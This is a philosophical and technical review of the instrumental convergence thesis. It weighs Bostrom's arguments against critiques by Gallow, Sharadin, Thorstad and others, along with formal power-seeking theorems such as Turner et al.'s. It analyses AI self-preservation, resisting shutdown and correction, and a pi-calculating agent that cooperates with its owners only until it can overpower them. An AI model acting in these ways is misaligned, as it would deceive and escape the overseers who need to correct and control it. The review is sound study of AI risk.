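Bostrom argues that an AI could have reason to keep acquiring resources even without the concern for status that often leads people to accumulate wealth. He calls the expectation that it would stop once it had enough computing power to run comfortably "entirely unwarranted". With mature technology, it could use matter and energy for almost any purpose, including building faster computers, backup systems and defences. Getting more of them would also become easy. The AI would need to launch only one probe, which could build copies of itself from whatever it found and begin to colonise much of the observable universe. Even an AI that cared only about its home planet could use distant resources to calculate how best to run the planet and to protect it.

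An agent that discounts the future may still have reason to keep expanding. It gives very little weight to resources it will acquire in 100 million years, but it gives equally little weight to the resources it would spend around that time on the probe to collect them.

All this requires that expansion take few resources and that the agent have no equals. Without the right technology, an agent may not find it worthwhile to spend resources to get more. An agent that starts late may find that others already hold everything within reach. If an agent suspects that other superintelligences exist, Bostrom says, strategic considerations complicate its reasons in ways that nobody fully understands, and these may be important qualifications to his examples. This is a large concession, because unlimited expansion is the part of the thesis that most obviously threatens people, and he argues for it mainly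 in the case of a singleton.

### The agent that wants 32 paperclips

Even a modest final goal can lead an agent to keep acquiring resources. In a footnote, Bostrom considers an agent whose only final goal is to make 32 paperclips. Its utility is 1 if 32 paperclips that meet the specifications exist, and 0 otherwise. The agent makes them and is 99 per cent sure that it got everything right, so its expected utility is 0.99. If each round of inspection would find and correct nine in ten of any remaining mistakes, one round raises expected utility to 0.999 and a second raises it to 0.9999. Each gain is a tenth of the previous one but never zero, so the agent always prefers another inspection to stopping, and it keeps acquiring resources to carry the inspections out. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom gives a version with a million paperclips, in which the AI can never quite rule out that it hallucinated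 making them.

Bostrom says this result holds only if the agent loses nothing it values by continuing and no other action has a higher expected utility. Because the gains are so small, either condition can easily fail. If each round reduces the agent's utility by 0.0001, it will inspect twice and stop, since a third round would add only 0.00009. A second goal would have a similar effect, because the agent could spend its time on that instead.

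The agent would also have to weigh danger. Suppose seizing a steelworks for its testing equipment carried a one-in-a-million risk that people would retaliate and destroy the paperclips. Once the agent's remaining doubt fell below one in a million, the seizure could only lower its expected utility.

The example also assumes an agent that always takes the action with the highest expected utility. An agent that accepted 99 per cent certainty would stop before the first inspection. Bostrom's footnote is a good reason not to assume that a limited goal guarantees limited behaviour, but such a goal would produce unlimited acquisition only under rather special conditions.

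### Must a rational agent keep its goals?

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom's reasoning about goal-content integrity is mistaken. They begin with instrumental rationality, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) defines as adopting suitable means to one's ends. They distinguish this from what they call ends-rationality, which is choosing the ends themselves for good reasons. Bostrom can't rely on ends-rationality, because his thesis is supposed to hold for almost any final goal, however pointless.

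Suppose an agent does what its goal requires until it drops the goal. After that, it no longer has to do anything for the goal. So the agent is never instrumentally irrational, because it never has a goal and fails to take the necessary means to it.

One critic in the LessWrong discussion of *A Timing Problem* answers with a simplified version of an example from the paper. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She knows that unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose the goal before she can finish. According to the paper, she may ignore the button without being irrational. The critic says she is irrational when she decides to ignore it, because at that moment she still wants a blue wall and keeping the goal is necessary for getting one.

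Southan, Ward and Semler anticipate this reply. They agree that it is normally irrational for someone to make sure she will lack the means to her goal tomorrow, but they treat the goal itself as a special case. By the second day, Marian no longer has the goal of painting the wall, so if it stays unpainted she hasn't failed at anything she is trying to do. The critic responds that failing to achieve a goal isn't what makes someone irrational. This seems right. A painter who took every sensible step but is stopped by a flood is unlucky, and a painter who never bothers to buy paint is irrational even if a neighbour brings her some. Marian's rationality depends on whether she took the necessary means while she had the goal. Southan, Ward and Semler therefore need some other reason to treat losing a goal differently from losing a paintbrush.

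Rhys Southan's replies in the discussion make the claim more modest. He accepts that keeping a goal usually makes success more likely, and so is usually rational. He denies only that dropping it is irrational, and he thinks an agent can have a final goal without caring whether it will still have that goal tomorrow. Another commenter describes two ways in which an agent might add up the value of its future:

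By its present goal: E[U₀(s₁) + U₀(s₂) + U₀(s₃) + …]

By whatever goal it has at the time: E[U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + U₃(s₃) + …]

Here E is the expected value, s₁, s₂ and so on are successive states of the world, U₀ is the agent's present utility function, and U₁, U₂ and so on are its later ones. An agent that judges future states by its present goal has a reason to protect that goal. If it now wants paperclips, for example, a future self that wanted cakes would make fewer of them. An agent that judges each state by whatever goal it has at the time does best by switching to a goal that is very easy to satisfy.

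Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) proved results about both kinds of agent in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. In their model, an agent can rewrite its own utility function at any step. Utility at each step lies between 0 and 1, and each step counts for γ times as much as the one before, where γ is less than 1. The highest possible total is 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 if γ is 0.9. An agent that judges the future by its future utility functions can reach this maximum by installing a function that always returns 1.

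Everitt and colleagues give the example of a chess program that finds a bug in its text interface and enters a command that rewrites its own utility function. It then has no reason to play good chess, and in the worst case its only goal is to stay in operation. A program that judges the future by its present utility function, and foresees the effects of rewriting it, leaves the function alone because its future self would play worse. If the program uses its present function but doesn't foresee those effects, it is indifferent to rewriting itself and may do so by accident, with bad results. Goal preservation therefore requires both foresight and evaluation by the present goal. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge the drawback that an agent meeting both conditions will resist its designers' attempts to correct a mistake in the original utility function.

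Southan says he doesn't assume either kind of agent or predict that AIs will change their goals. But an agent that ranks whole futures by its present goal can't be indifferent between keeping and losing that goal when losing it leads to fewer paperclips. So Bostrom's argument, with the exceptions he allows, still holds for an agent that maximises expected utility over a long future.

The timing paper is more successful against the idea that goal preservation follows from means-end reasoning alone. Judging the future by one's present goal is an extra assumption, though a natural one. A commenter who defends Bostrom's conclusion openly relies on it. He thinks people are likely to build AIs that judge the future this way, because humans roughly do so and nobody has a good plan for building very useful AIs that don't. Southan finds this plausible, but points out that it is a claim about the AIs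 people will probably build, whereas Bostrom and Omohundro wanted a claim that would cover even a superintelligence radically unlike anything now known.

### Cooperation while it pays

An agent can gain or lose instrumental reasons as its circumstances change, so they are a poor basis for trust. For example, the designers of Bostrom's pi-calculating agent might set it up to get the most decimals by helping people, perhaps because they own the computers and will provide more if it behaves well.

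Suppose the agent can calculate 10¹⁵ decimals by cooperating with its owners or 10¹⁶ by overpowering them, but none if it tries to overpower them and fails. If p is the probability of success, an attempt yields p × 10¹⁶ decimals on average, so the agent makes one only when p is greater than 0.1. It is equally helpful when p is 0.01 or 0.09, but at 0.11 it turns on its owners, although its goal has not changed. Years of good behaviour would have given them little evidence about that goal, because an agent that cared about them would have behaved in the same way.

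## Does being useful for most goals make something likely to be pursued?

The pi-calculating agent would always benefit from controlling its owners' computers, but whether it tries to take control depends on how likely it is to succeed and what it would lose by failing.

In a single sentence, Bostrom goes from saying that something is useful for most goals to saying that agents are likely to pursue it. Gallow (2024) rejects that step in *Instrumental Divergence*. He says that being a billionaire might well help him get what he wants, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because the attempt would take time he values more than the money and might fail.

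The paperclip machine is in the same position when it plans only three years ahead. If someone gave it a second factory on the first day, its output would double, so a second factory would clearly be useful. But building one would halt production for two years, which costs more paperclips than the new factory could make in the year left, so the machine doesn't build. In general, an agent that maximises expected utility pursues something only if

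p × U(success) + (1 − p) × U(failure) > U(best alternative)

where p is the probability that the attempt succeeds, and the utilities take account of whatever the attempt uses up. Knowing that something would be useful to have tells us little about the other terms.

People who discuss AI risk often say that an AI "will be incentivised" to get something, and conclude that it will probably try. Gallow points out that the phrase can mean either that the AI would benefit from having the thing or that it would be rational for the AI to pursue it. The first claim is easier to defend, but only the second gives a reason to expect the AI to try.

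One reply is that a superintelligence could get resources and technology so easily that it would nearly always think them worth the trouble. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who assumes the drawbacks are small is assuming something about the agent's goals, which a believer in the orthogonality thesis should be wary of doing. Gallow is only partly right, because how long a factory takes to build and how often construction fails depend mostly on the builder's skill. If the paperclip machine could build its second factory in two months with no risk of failure, it would make about 5.7 million paperclips in three years instead of 3 million, so it would build the factory even though its goal hadn't changed. Greater ability therefore makes an agent more likely to pursue what would be useful to it, unless it objects to the pursuit itself.

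Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that an agent may not pursue something even if it would help achieve many of the agent's goals. Money would help him achieve many of his, but he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. He calls Bostrom's claim that some things are useful for most goals Goal Realization, and the claim that agents are likely to pursue those things Goal Pursuit. Several later writers, including Dung, state the instrumental convergence thesis as Goal Realization alone, and Thorstad criticises such writers for then assuming or arguing that Goal Pursuit follows. He adds that even Goal Pursuit leaves open how much of a thing agents will pursue. For example, he hopes to receive his salary every month, but that doesn't mean he wants to rule the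 world.

Both examples show that Bostrom's conclusion needs a separate argument, but neither refutes it. Thorstad's scruples are further goals of his own, and an agent that wanted only money would rob the bank. A defender of the conclusion has to show that seeking resources or survival, even with its downsides, is better than the agent's other options for enough goals and in enough situations to make that behavior likely.

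### What it means to promote a goal

Sharadin (2024), in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, also finds a difficulty in the claim about usefulness. Nearly everyone agrees that an agent has an instrumental reason to do something if it promotes one of the agent's goals. Someone who wants to stay dry has a reason to put up an umbrella, unless it is full of holes. So if almost every superintelligence has a reason to acquire extreme amounts of physical resources, trying to acquire them must promote almost any goal. Sharadin asks what "promote" means here.

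The natural answer, and apparently Bostrom's, is that an action promotes a goal if it makes success more probable. This definition needs a baseline for comparison, and Sharadin tests three using the example of an academic called Artie.

Perhaps an action promotes a goal only if it makes success more probable than doing nothing would. Suppose Artie has applied for a job and will get it unless he does something further, such as sending a follow-up email. Doing nothing is then his only way to promote his goal, but it can't make success more probable than doing nothing.

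Perhaps an action promotes a goal if it makes success more likely than it would be if the person didn't perform the action. Suppose a job applicant could guarantee himself the job by emailing either the department chair or the dean, and would email the dean if he didn't email the chair. Emailing the chair then doesn't change his probability of getting the job, so on this view it doesn't promote his goal, even though it guarantees success.

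The last candidate is the probability just before he acts. Artie now wants tenure. He has a 0.88 probability of publishing regularly, which would give him a 0.95 chance of tenure, and a 0.1 probability of publishing sporadically, which would give him a 0.75 chance. Otherwise he will publish nothing and have almost no chance. His overall chance is therefore about 0.91. Publishing sporadically would lower it to 0.75, so by this standard it works against his goal, even though it's far better than publishing nothing.

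Sharadin concludes that an action never promotes a goal on its own, but only in comparison with a particular alternative. Doing X rather than Y promotes goal G if

P(G | X) > P(G | Y)

Sporadic publication promotes tenure compared with no publication, but not compared with regular publication.

On this account, Bostrom also has to say what alternative he is comparing resource-seeking with. Seeking extreme amounts of resources rather than none would promote almost any goal. That is worrying only if the agent has no other options, and people could give it a third option by making moderate amounts easy to get. Sharadin suggests a basic income for artificial agents. He compares the argument to a warning that Brett, whatever he wants, has a reason to eat people rather than poison. The warning is true, but people need to avoid Brett only if he is about to run out of other food.

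An AI agent would be much more dangerous if it had a reason to seek extreme rather than moderate amounts of resources, but many goals don't provide one. Someone who wants a stick of gum from the corner shop is as likely to get it with one dollar as with a million, and a million dollars would make it harder for someone to achieve the goal of being middle-class.

Sharadin also considers a rival account, on which an action promotes a goal by making the world fit it better. On this account, an agent trying to count every grain of sand promotes its goal with each grain it counts, but not by acquiring a warehouse full of computers, unless owning computers is part of the goal. This makes the critic's case too easily, because buying paint doesn't make a wall any bluer either, yet it's an obvious step towards painting the wall blue. Sharadin acknowledges that defenders of the account usually add that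 raising the probability of success also promotes a goal, which brings back the question of alternatives.

Most of Bostrom's examples are open-ended goals, such as calculating pi, for which more resources always seem useful. Sharadin replies that nobody has shown that such goals are common among those a superintelligence might have. He also argues that an agent might do better having extreme resources than moderate ones and still do worse by pursuing them, because a larger project is harder to carry out and can fail more disastrously.

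An agent that maximises expected utility already compares each action with its alternatives, so Sharadin's account doesn't weaken an argument that makes the same comparison. It does rule out inferring from "more is better" that almost any agent has reason to seek as much as it can. But as he acknowledges, a few modest goals can't refute a thesis about a wide range of goals. Gallow and Tarsney both go beyond individual examples by treating the agent's goal as random and working out what the agent would probably do.

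### Gallow's random goals

Gallow starts by granting Bostrom the assumptions that a superintelligence has goals and maximises expected utility, and that its goals might as well be drawn at random unless someone designs them carefully.

Gallow's model has a finite list of worlds, each a complete way that history might go. The agent's utility function gives each world a number. Nobody knows these numbers, so Gallow treats them as random, subject to three conditions. The average is the same for every world, so there is no reason to expect the agent to prefer one to another. Each number is equally likely to be a given distance above or below the average. The numbers are also independent, so learning how much the agent values some worlds doesn't help predict how much it values the rest.

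The possible worlds an agent ranks include its own choices. An agent that wants to calculate pi may also dislike interruptions, so it could value a future less if it had to stop calculating for a while to take over the planet. Gallow doesn't want to rule out such preferences in advance.

Goals that give no support to Bostrom's list are easy to find. Suppose an agent's only goal is to deliver a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. If it stopped to improve its mind, develop new technology or hoard resources, the milk would arrive later. Gallow proves that for any available act, infinitely many utility functions make it the best one. This doesn't contradict Bostrom, who says only that agents are likely to seek the things on his list, so Gallow turns to probabilities.

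He first proves that an agent with random goals is exactly as likely to prefer act A to act B as to prefer B to A. Every utility function that favours A has an equally probable mirror image that favours B, in which each number that was above the average is the same distance below it, and vice versa.

When an agent has three or more acts to choose from, it can be more likely to choose some than others. Gallow calls an act convergent, in a minimal sense, if an agent choosing among n acts picks it with a probability greater than 1/n. An act can pass this test and still be very unlikely. People who pick a number between one and a billion are more likely to choose 500,000,000 than 456,034, but few choose either. Gallow finds three kinds of act that tend to pass.

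**Acts that leave less to chance.** An act's expected utility is an average of the numbers for the worlds it might lead to. If an act could lead to many different worlds, high and low numbers tend to cancel out, and the average is seldom extreme. If it leads to one world for certain, nothing cancels. When the numbers follow a normal distribution with the same spread for every world, the spread of the act's expected utility is proportional to

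√(Σ P(w | A)²)

Here P(w | A) is the probability of world w if the agent performs act A. The square root is 1 for an act with a certain result and 1/2 for an act with four equally likely results. An act with a wider spread is more often the best of several, and also more often the worst. If an agent can choose one act with a certain result or either of two acts with four equally likely results each, it will choose the certain one about 40 per cent of the time and each of the others about 30 per cent.

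**Acts that preserve the agent's goals.** Suppose an agent can keep its present goals and later choose between prizes a and b, or adopt new goals that will make it choose a. The three possible outcomes are old goals and a, old goals and b, and new goals and a. If the values the agent assigns to these outcomes come from the same distribution, each outcome is equally likely to be the one it now values most. Two of the three involve keeping its goals, so it keeps them with probability 2/3. Gallow expects the same reasoning to apply to many other decisions, though not all. The argument assumes that the agent judges the future by its present goals, as most defenders of goal-content integrity do.

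**Acts that keep later choices open.** Suppose an agent is offered five prizes, one a day. Each day it can take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next one, but it must take the fifth if it gets that far. The first prize is its favourite only one time in five, so it waits on the first day four times in five. This holds for an agent that commits to a complete plan at the start, since four of the five plans begin with waiting. It also holds for an agent that predicts its own later choices, because it compares the first prize with the best of the other four.

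This last bias does not always favour survival, even though an agent that no longer exists has no choices left. Gallow shows this with a game of Russian roulette. On each turn, the agent can take a safe option, which keeps it alive and ends the game, or pull the trigger and run a one-in-six risk of death. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. Many more plans begin with pulling the trigger than with playing safe, so an agent with random goals is much more likely to pull it. The bias is towards acts that might lead to more choices, even if they might also leave the agent with none.

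Gallow also finds no general bias towards resources, technology or cognitive enhancement, because acquiring them isn't guaranteed to leave less to chance or open up more choices. Enhancement may even leave more to chance, since an agent can't easily predict what it will choose once it is smarter. If the agent is a new and disruptive force in the world, its survival can also leave more to chance, because history may be easier to predict without it.

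The roulette game is unusual in that playing safe ends the agent's choices. In most situations, an agent has far more decisions left to make if it survives than if it is destroyed, and Gallow accepts that the biases he identifies may coincide with survival or power in particular cases. He objects to the claim that they do so in general, but he doesn't estimate how often they coincide, because he knows of no natural way to assign probabilities to the decisions a superintelligence might face. He therefore shows that Bostrom's conclusion doesn't follow from rationality and random goals alone, but leaves open whether it is true of the decisions a superintelligence would actually face.

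### Moves that pay off later

When Gallow posted a draft of *Instrumental Convergence?* online, one commenter objected that it contained no actions like those on Bostrom's list. Agents acquire resources or improve their technology to be better placed later, but a choice between two isolated acts leaves no later choices to prepare for. Gallow replied that his results also cover plans. If an agent chooses a whole plan at the start, then for any two plans it is as likely to prefer one as the other.

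The commenter accepted this but said that what matters is how often the best of all the plans begins with a particular move, rather than how any two plans compare. In Gallow's own prize game, where a player can take today's prize or wait for tomorrow's, either plan in any pair is equally likely to be the better one. Yet the best plan overall begins with waiting four times in five. Similarly, nearly every agent's best plan could begin with improving its technology, even if no single plan that does so had an advantage over any single plan that doesn't.

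Gallow thought that two of the biases he described would have opposite effects here. More plans may begin with a move that increases the agent's power, but such plans also tend to be less predictable, and he said he had no idea which effect would be stronger. The commenter then proposed a case that avoids both. The world consists of 1,000 numbers, and the agent has a million turns to adjust them. It can use its first turn to improve its technology, which makes every later adjustment ten times as large but doesn't give it more actions to choose from. The commenter expected nearly all agents to make the improvement.

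Whether agents would probably pursue something useful for most goals depends on whether Gallow's condition holds, which is that the values of different worlds are independent. Suppose a robot on a 100-metre track has ten moves of up to one metre each, but can use the first to fit better wheels that let it move up to ten metres in each of the other nine. If its goal is to finish as close as possible to a randomly chosen spot, it should fit the wheels whenever the spot is more than ten metres away, which is nine times in ten. But this goal violates Gallow's condition, because the robot values neighbouring finishing points almost equally. Under the condition, we could infer nothing about the value of finishing at 51 metres from the value of finishing at 50, and each route to the same point would have its own unrelated value. Longer moves would then help only if they gave the robot more possible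 histories to choose from.

Another commenter rejected the independence condition, arguing that we should expect agents to value similar worlds similarly. This objection is strong because it applies to almost every goal in the debate. A paperclip machine, for example, values a world with 1,001 paperclips very slightly more than one with 1,000. Gallow's condition is a natural way to represent complete ignorance, and he asked his critics to suggest a better one. But under his condition, a typical goal assigns unrelated values to similar worlds, and general-purpose tools are of little use for a goal like that.

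The same commenter agreed with Gallow's conclusion for a different reason. The commenter argued that talk of "most goals" is arbitrary at best, because the only meaningful probabilities are those that result from how people actually train AI systems. The orthogonality thesis leaves open how probable a goal is given the method of building the agent, and no theorem about random goals can establish that probability.

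### Tarsney's random agent

Tarsney thinks there is "something importantly right" in the idea that power is a convergent instrumental goal, and he tries to prove as much of it as he can. In his model, an agent passes through a finite series of choices and chance events until it reaches one of at least three final outcomes. It cares which outcome it reaches but not how it gets there. Each available strategy amounts to a lottery, a list of outcomes with a probability for each. The agent's position therefore matters only because it determines which lotteries the agent can still bring about.

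Tarsney defines a random agent as one that maximises expected utility and chooses at random when its options tie. Its utility function gives each outcome a number from 0 to 1, and is drawn from a probability distribution that meets three conditions. Swapping utilities between outcomes must produce an equally probable function, so that the distribution favours no outcome over another. Every region of possible utility functions, however small, must have a probability above zero. And the probability that the agent values all outcomes equally must be zero, since such an agent would have no goals.

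Tarsney then defines three strengths of convergence. Suppose a ranking places one position above another, and a random agent has to choose between them. The ranking is weakly convergent if the agent is at least as likely to choose the higher position as the lower one, strictly convergent if it is more likely to choose the higher one, and absolutely convergent if it chooses the higher one with probability 1. Each definition requires this to hold for every probability distribution that meets the three conditions.

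### Power as a wider range of lotteries

The simplest way to rank positions by power is by inclusion, where one position gives an agent more power than another if it offers all the same lotteries and at least one more. Suppose one position lets the agent choose outcome a or b, while another lets it choose a, b or c. If its favourite is c, which happens one time in three if no outcomes tie, it takes the larger set. Otherwise it can get its favourite from either position and chooses between them at random, so it takes the larger set with probability 1/3 + 1/2 × 2/3 = 2/3 overall.

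Tarsney proves that inclusion is always strictly convergent. The larger set is never worse for the agent, since it contains the best option in the smaller one, and it is sometimes better. An agent can mix its strategies at random, so the lotteries available to it form a shape with no dents or holes. As a result, if a lottery is only in the larger set, some utility function ranks it above everything in the smaller set, and so do slightly different functions. Together, these functions have a probability above zero. An agent with one of them always chooses the larger set, and any other agent chooses it at least half the time, so the overall probability of choosing the larger set is greater than one half.

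A stricter ranking, interiority, requires the smaller set to lie inside the larger one without touching its edge. From the stronger position, the agent can do anything it could do from the weaker one, and can also shift a little probability from any outcome to any other. For example, if the weaker position offers only an equal chance of a, b and c, the stronger one might let the agent move up to one percentage point of probability between any two of them. Any agent that prefers some outcomes to others can use this to shift probability from a worse outcome to a better one, so interiority is absolutely convergent.

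These proofs do not require the values of different outcomes to be independent, so the main objection to Gallow's model doesn't affect them. They also imply that, under interiority, an agent will take at least a small risk to reach the stronger position, because it strictly prefers that position. If the weaker position is worth 0.5 to the agent and the stronger one 0.6, it will accept up to a one-in-six chance of an outcome worth nothing. But the risk it will accept depends on its goal and may be tiny.

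Survival fits inclusion fairly well. Once an agent has been destroyed, the only lottery left is whatever will happen without it. If it survives, it can produce roughly the same lottery by doing nothing, and it usually has other options too. This involves some idealisation, because an idle agent isn't equivalent to a destroyed one if, for example, people spend years trying to shut it down. Information also fits inclusion, because an agent that learns something for free can still act as if it hadn't. Resources such as money, energy and computing power come closer to interiority, since they can help with whatever an agent is trying to do, although Tarsney admits that it is an idealisation to suppose they help with every possible end.

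Gallow gets a different result for survival mainly because his agents can care about the whole course of history. One of them might prefer being destroyed to sitting idle, even if everything else turned out the same. Tarsney accepts that real agents may have preferences about their own actions, including an aversion to seeking power, and that no goal would then be absolutely convergent. But he suggests that someone who knows nothing about an agent's goals has no more reason to expect an aversion to power than an attraction to it.

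Gallow also doubts that such theorems would be informative. If power means being able to pursue one's ends without giving anything up, it is useful by definition. But birthday candles are never a disadvantage either if having them requires no sacrifice, and nobody predicts that superintelligent machines will carry them. Tarsney replies that his results are elementary but informative, since they imply that agents will sometimes give something up to gain power. He concedes that real choices rarely satisfy inclusion or interiority, because nearly every action rules something out. An agent that spends a year acquiring a steelworks can't spend that year making paperclips, so neither course offers all the lotteries of the other.

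He therefore tries a looser ranking, in which it doesn't matter which particular outcomes an agent can bring about. One position counts as more powerful if its lotteries include a relabelled copy of the other's. Alexander Turner and colleagues had already used this idea in theorems about agents trained by reward. This relabelled version of inclusion is only weakly convergent. Suppose one option gives outcomes a, b and c probabilities of (1/2, 1/3, 1/6), and the other lets the agent choose between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). The second option contains a copy of the first option's lottery, with a and b exchanged, plus an extra lottery. Yet an agent that prefers a to b will always take the first option, and one that prefers b to a will always take the second, so a random agent is equally likely to take either. Tarsney proves that the relabelled version of interiority, however, is strictly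 convergent.

### Why power has no complete ranking

Even the looser rankings leave many positions unranked, and Tarsney proves that this is unavoidable. Suppose there are four possible outcomes and the agent has two options. "Remove" lets it eliminate one outcome, which gives each of the other three a probability of 1/3. "Boost" lets it raise one outcome's probability to 1/2, which gives each of the other three a probability of 1/6.

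An agent that dislikes one outcome and is equally happy with the rest should choose "remove". Eliminating the disliked outcome gives the agent an expected utility of 1, while "boost" would leave that outcome with a probability of 1/6, for an expected utility of 5/6. An agent that likes only one outcome should choose "boost", which gives that outcome a probability of 1/2 instead of 1/3.

| Agent's utilities for the four outcomes | "Remove" | "Boost" |
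|---|---|---|
| Dislikes one outcome: 0, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Likes one outcome: 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Tarsney's conditions allow a probability distribution in which nearly all agents closely resemble the one that dislikes a single outcome, or the one that likes a single outcome. A random agent would almost always choose "remove" under the first distribution and "boost" under the second, so no ranking that compares every pair of positions can be even weakly convergent.

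A numerical measure of power doesn't solve the problem. Tarsney considers a measure that takes the highest probability the agent could give to each possible set of outcomes and averages these over all the sets. "Remove" and "boost" both score 31/48, even though either could be the choice of nearly every agent. To predict which one an agent will prefer, we need to know something about its goals. An agent that finds most outcomes acceptable wants protection against the few bad ones, while an agent that finds most outcomes nearly worthless wants to make the few good ones likelier. A machine that wants as many paperclips as possible is probably closer to the second kind, since most possible futures contain far fewer paperclips than the maximum.

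### Near-absolute power

The ranking problem disappears for absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Absolute power gives every agent the highest expected utility that its goals allow, so no agent prefers any other position, and most positions are strictly worse. Perfect certainty may be impossible in practice, but an agent's expected utility changes only gradually as the probabilities it can give to outcomes change. An agent that can bring about nearly any outcome with near-certainty is therefore almost as well off.

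Agents still differ in how much they would risk for absolute power. Suppose an agent can either choose "boost" or make a bid for absolute power, and a failed bid would leave it with nothing it values. The agent that likes only one outcome will make the bid if its chance of success is better than 1/2, while the agent that dislikes only one outcome needs a chance better than 5/6. If the second agent can choose "remove" instead of "boost", it has no reason to take any risk, because it can already be certain of an outcome it likes.

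Tarsney thinks these results may predict little in a world like ours, where even the most powerful people can't hope for absolute power and seeking power is often dangerous. They would predict more about a superintelligence that had a good chance of getting close to absolute power. Almost any agent that maximises expected utility would be tempted by that much power, unless its prospects were already very good or the attempt would badly set back its goals. Tarsney doesn't claim that the goals of real AI systems will resemble a random draw, and those goals might include a strong aversion to seeking power.

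## Theorems about agents trained by reward

Tarsney's agent cares only about the final outcome. The best-known theorems about power-seeking instead use a model from reinforcement learning, in which an agent collects reward at every step.

This model is a Markov decision process, in which the world is always in one of a list of states. At each step the agent takes an action, which leads to a new state with some probability. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the present state and the action. The agent receives a reward for each state it visits. As in Everitt and colleagues' model, each step's reward counts γ times as much as the previous step's, where γ is a number between 0 and 1 called the discount rate. A policy is a rule that determines what the agent does in each state, and an optimal policy has the highest expected total of discounted reward.

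Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, asked what optimal policies usually do in a given environment when we don't know the reward function. The paper appeared at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2021, and most later theorems build on it. It defines an agent's power in state s as its average ability to achieve a range of goals:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

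Here V*(s, γ) is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from state s onwards if it follows the best policy for reward function R. The E averages over reward functions drawn from a probability distribution, so a state scores well if it is a good starting point for many different goals. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for s itself, because the agent gets it whatever it does next. What remains is a sum of future rewards with weights γ, γ², γ³ and so on, which add up to γ/(1 − γ). Multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ turns the sum into an average reward per step, which doesn't grow without limit as γ approaches 1.

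Suppose the reward for each state is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. After shutdown the agent stays in one state forever, so its power is the average of one such number, which is 1/2. An agent that can step into either of two states and stay there gets the larger of two random numbers, which averages 2/3. With n states to choose from, the average is n/(n + 1).

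The definition of power assumes that the agent knows the best policy. By that standard, anyone has the power to win the lottery, because some policy picks the winning ticket. Turner and colleagues acknowledge the problem and give a second version of the formula that uses the best policy the agent knows.

### Counting reward functions

A state's power depends on which reward functions are included in the average. If the only one gives 1 for shutdown and 0 for every other state, shutdown is the most powerful state. To avoid this dependence, Turner and colleagues consider every way of reassigning a reward function's values among the states. A claim holds for "most reward functions" if, for every starting function, at least as many of these reassignments support the claim as contradict it.

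For example, suppose a robot can enter either a room with two chairs or a room with three, and can't come out again. In both rooms it can go straight to any chair, stay there forever or move between chairs. Whatever it can do in the small room, it can also do with two of the chairs in the large one. Suppose the chairs in the small room are worth 9 and 1, and those in the large room 4, 3 and 2. The robot should choose the small room. But if we swap the 9 with the 4 and the 1 with the 3, it should choose the large one. The same swap makes the large room better for every reward function that favours the small room, and it never turns two different functions into the same one. So at least as many rearrangements of the rewards favour the large room as the small one. With these five numbers, the large room is better in 72 of the 120 rearrangements.

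Using swaps of this kind, Turner and colleagues prove two main results:

- **States with more options have more power.** If the options at state s include a copy of the options at state t, then s has at least as much power as t for most reward functions.
- **Keeping options open tends to be optimal.** Suppose action a leads to a region whose options include a copy of those in the region that action b leads to, and the agent has no other way into either region. Then, for most reward functions, a is at least as likely as b to be optimal.

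Both results hold at every discount rate, but few environments contain exact copies. The paper therefore adds a result for agents that maximise their average reward over an endless future, so that rewards along the way make no difference. Such agents tend not to settle in any one state, because there are others to settle in, but they may still pass through it. A robot might cross the middle of a room, for instance, but it is unlikely to stay there forever. An agent can't pass through shutdown, so it tends to avoid shutdown altogether. In Pac-Man, running into the nearest ghost leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive leaves thousands of places to end up. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though most of them look nothing like the game's usual score.

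### Shutdown or the door

Suppose an agent can either shut down or go through a door, behind which it can choose between two rooms. Shutdown and the two rooms are final states, and only the final state matters to the agent. If the three rewards are 10, 5 and 0, there are six ways to assign them:

| Shutdown | Room A | Room B | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Shutdown |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Shutdown |
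| 5 | 10 | 0 | Door |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Door |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Door |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Door |

Shutdown is best in two cases out of six. The chance is also one in three if the three rewards are independent draws from one continuous distribution, since each final state is equally likely to have the highest reward. With n rooms behind the door, shutdown is best one time in n + 1, so with 99 rooms it is best one time in 100.

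The fraction depends on the assumptions. An agent with γ = 0 looks only one step ahead, so it compares shutdown with the hallway behind the door, and each is best under half of the reward assignments. If both rooms always had the same reward, shutdown would also be best under half of the assignments, and adding more rooms with that reward would make no difference. Engineers also don't choose rewards at random. An engineer who wants the agent to shut down can give shutdown the highest reward, even though few of the possible assignments do so. Turner and colleagues note that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but suspect that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

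Even in this model, an agent doesn't always do best by seeking more power. In one of the paper's examples, the more powerful of two states gives access to three places to settle, and the less powerful one to two of the same three. An agent with random rewards does best to go straight to the less powerful state two times in three, because going through the more powerful one first would be a detour. It should go to the more powerful state only if the third place gives it the most reward.

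### Taking resources from places the agent doesn't value

Turner and colleagues mention resources only when they conjecture that optimal policies with γ close to 1 tend to accumulate them at other agents' expense. An earlier paper, *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016), models resources directly. It divides the universe into regions. At each step the agent allocates resources among the regions, and its actions there can use up resources or produce more. The agent's utility is the sum of the values it gives to the final state of each region. It is indifferent to a region if it gives the same value to every state that region could be in.

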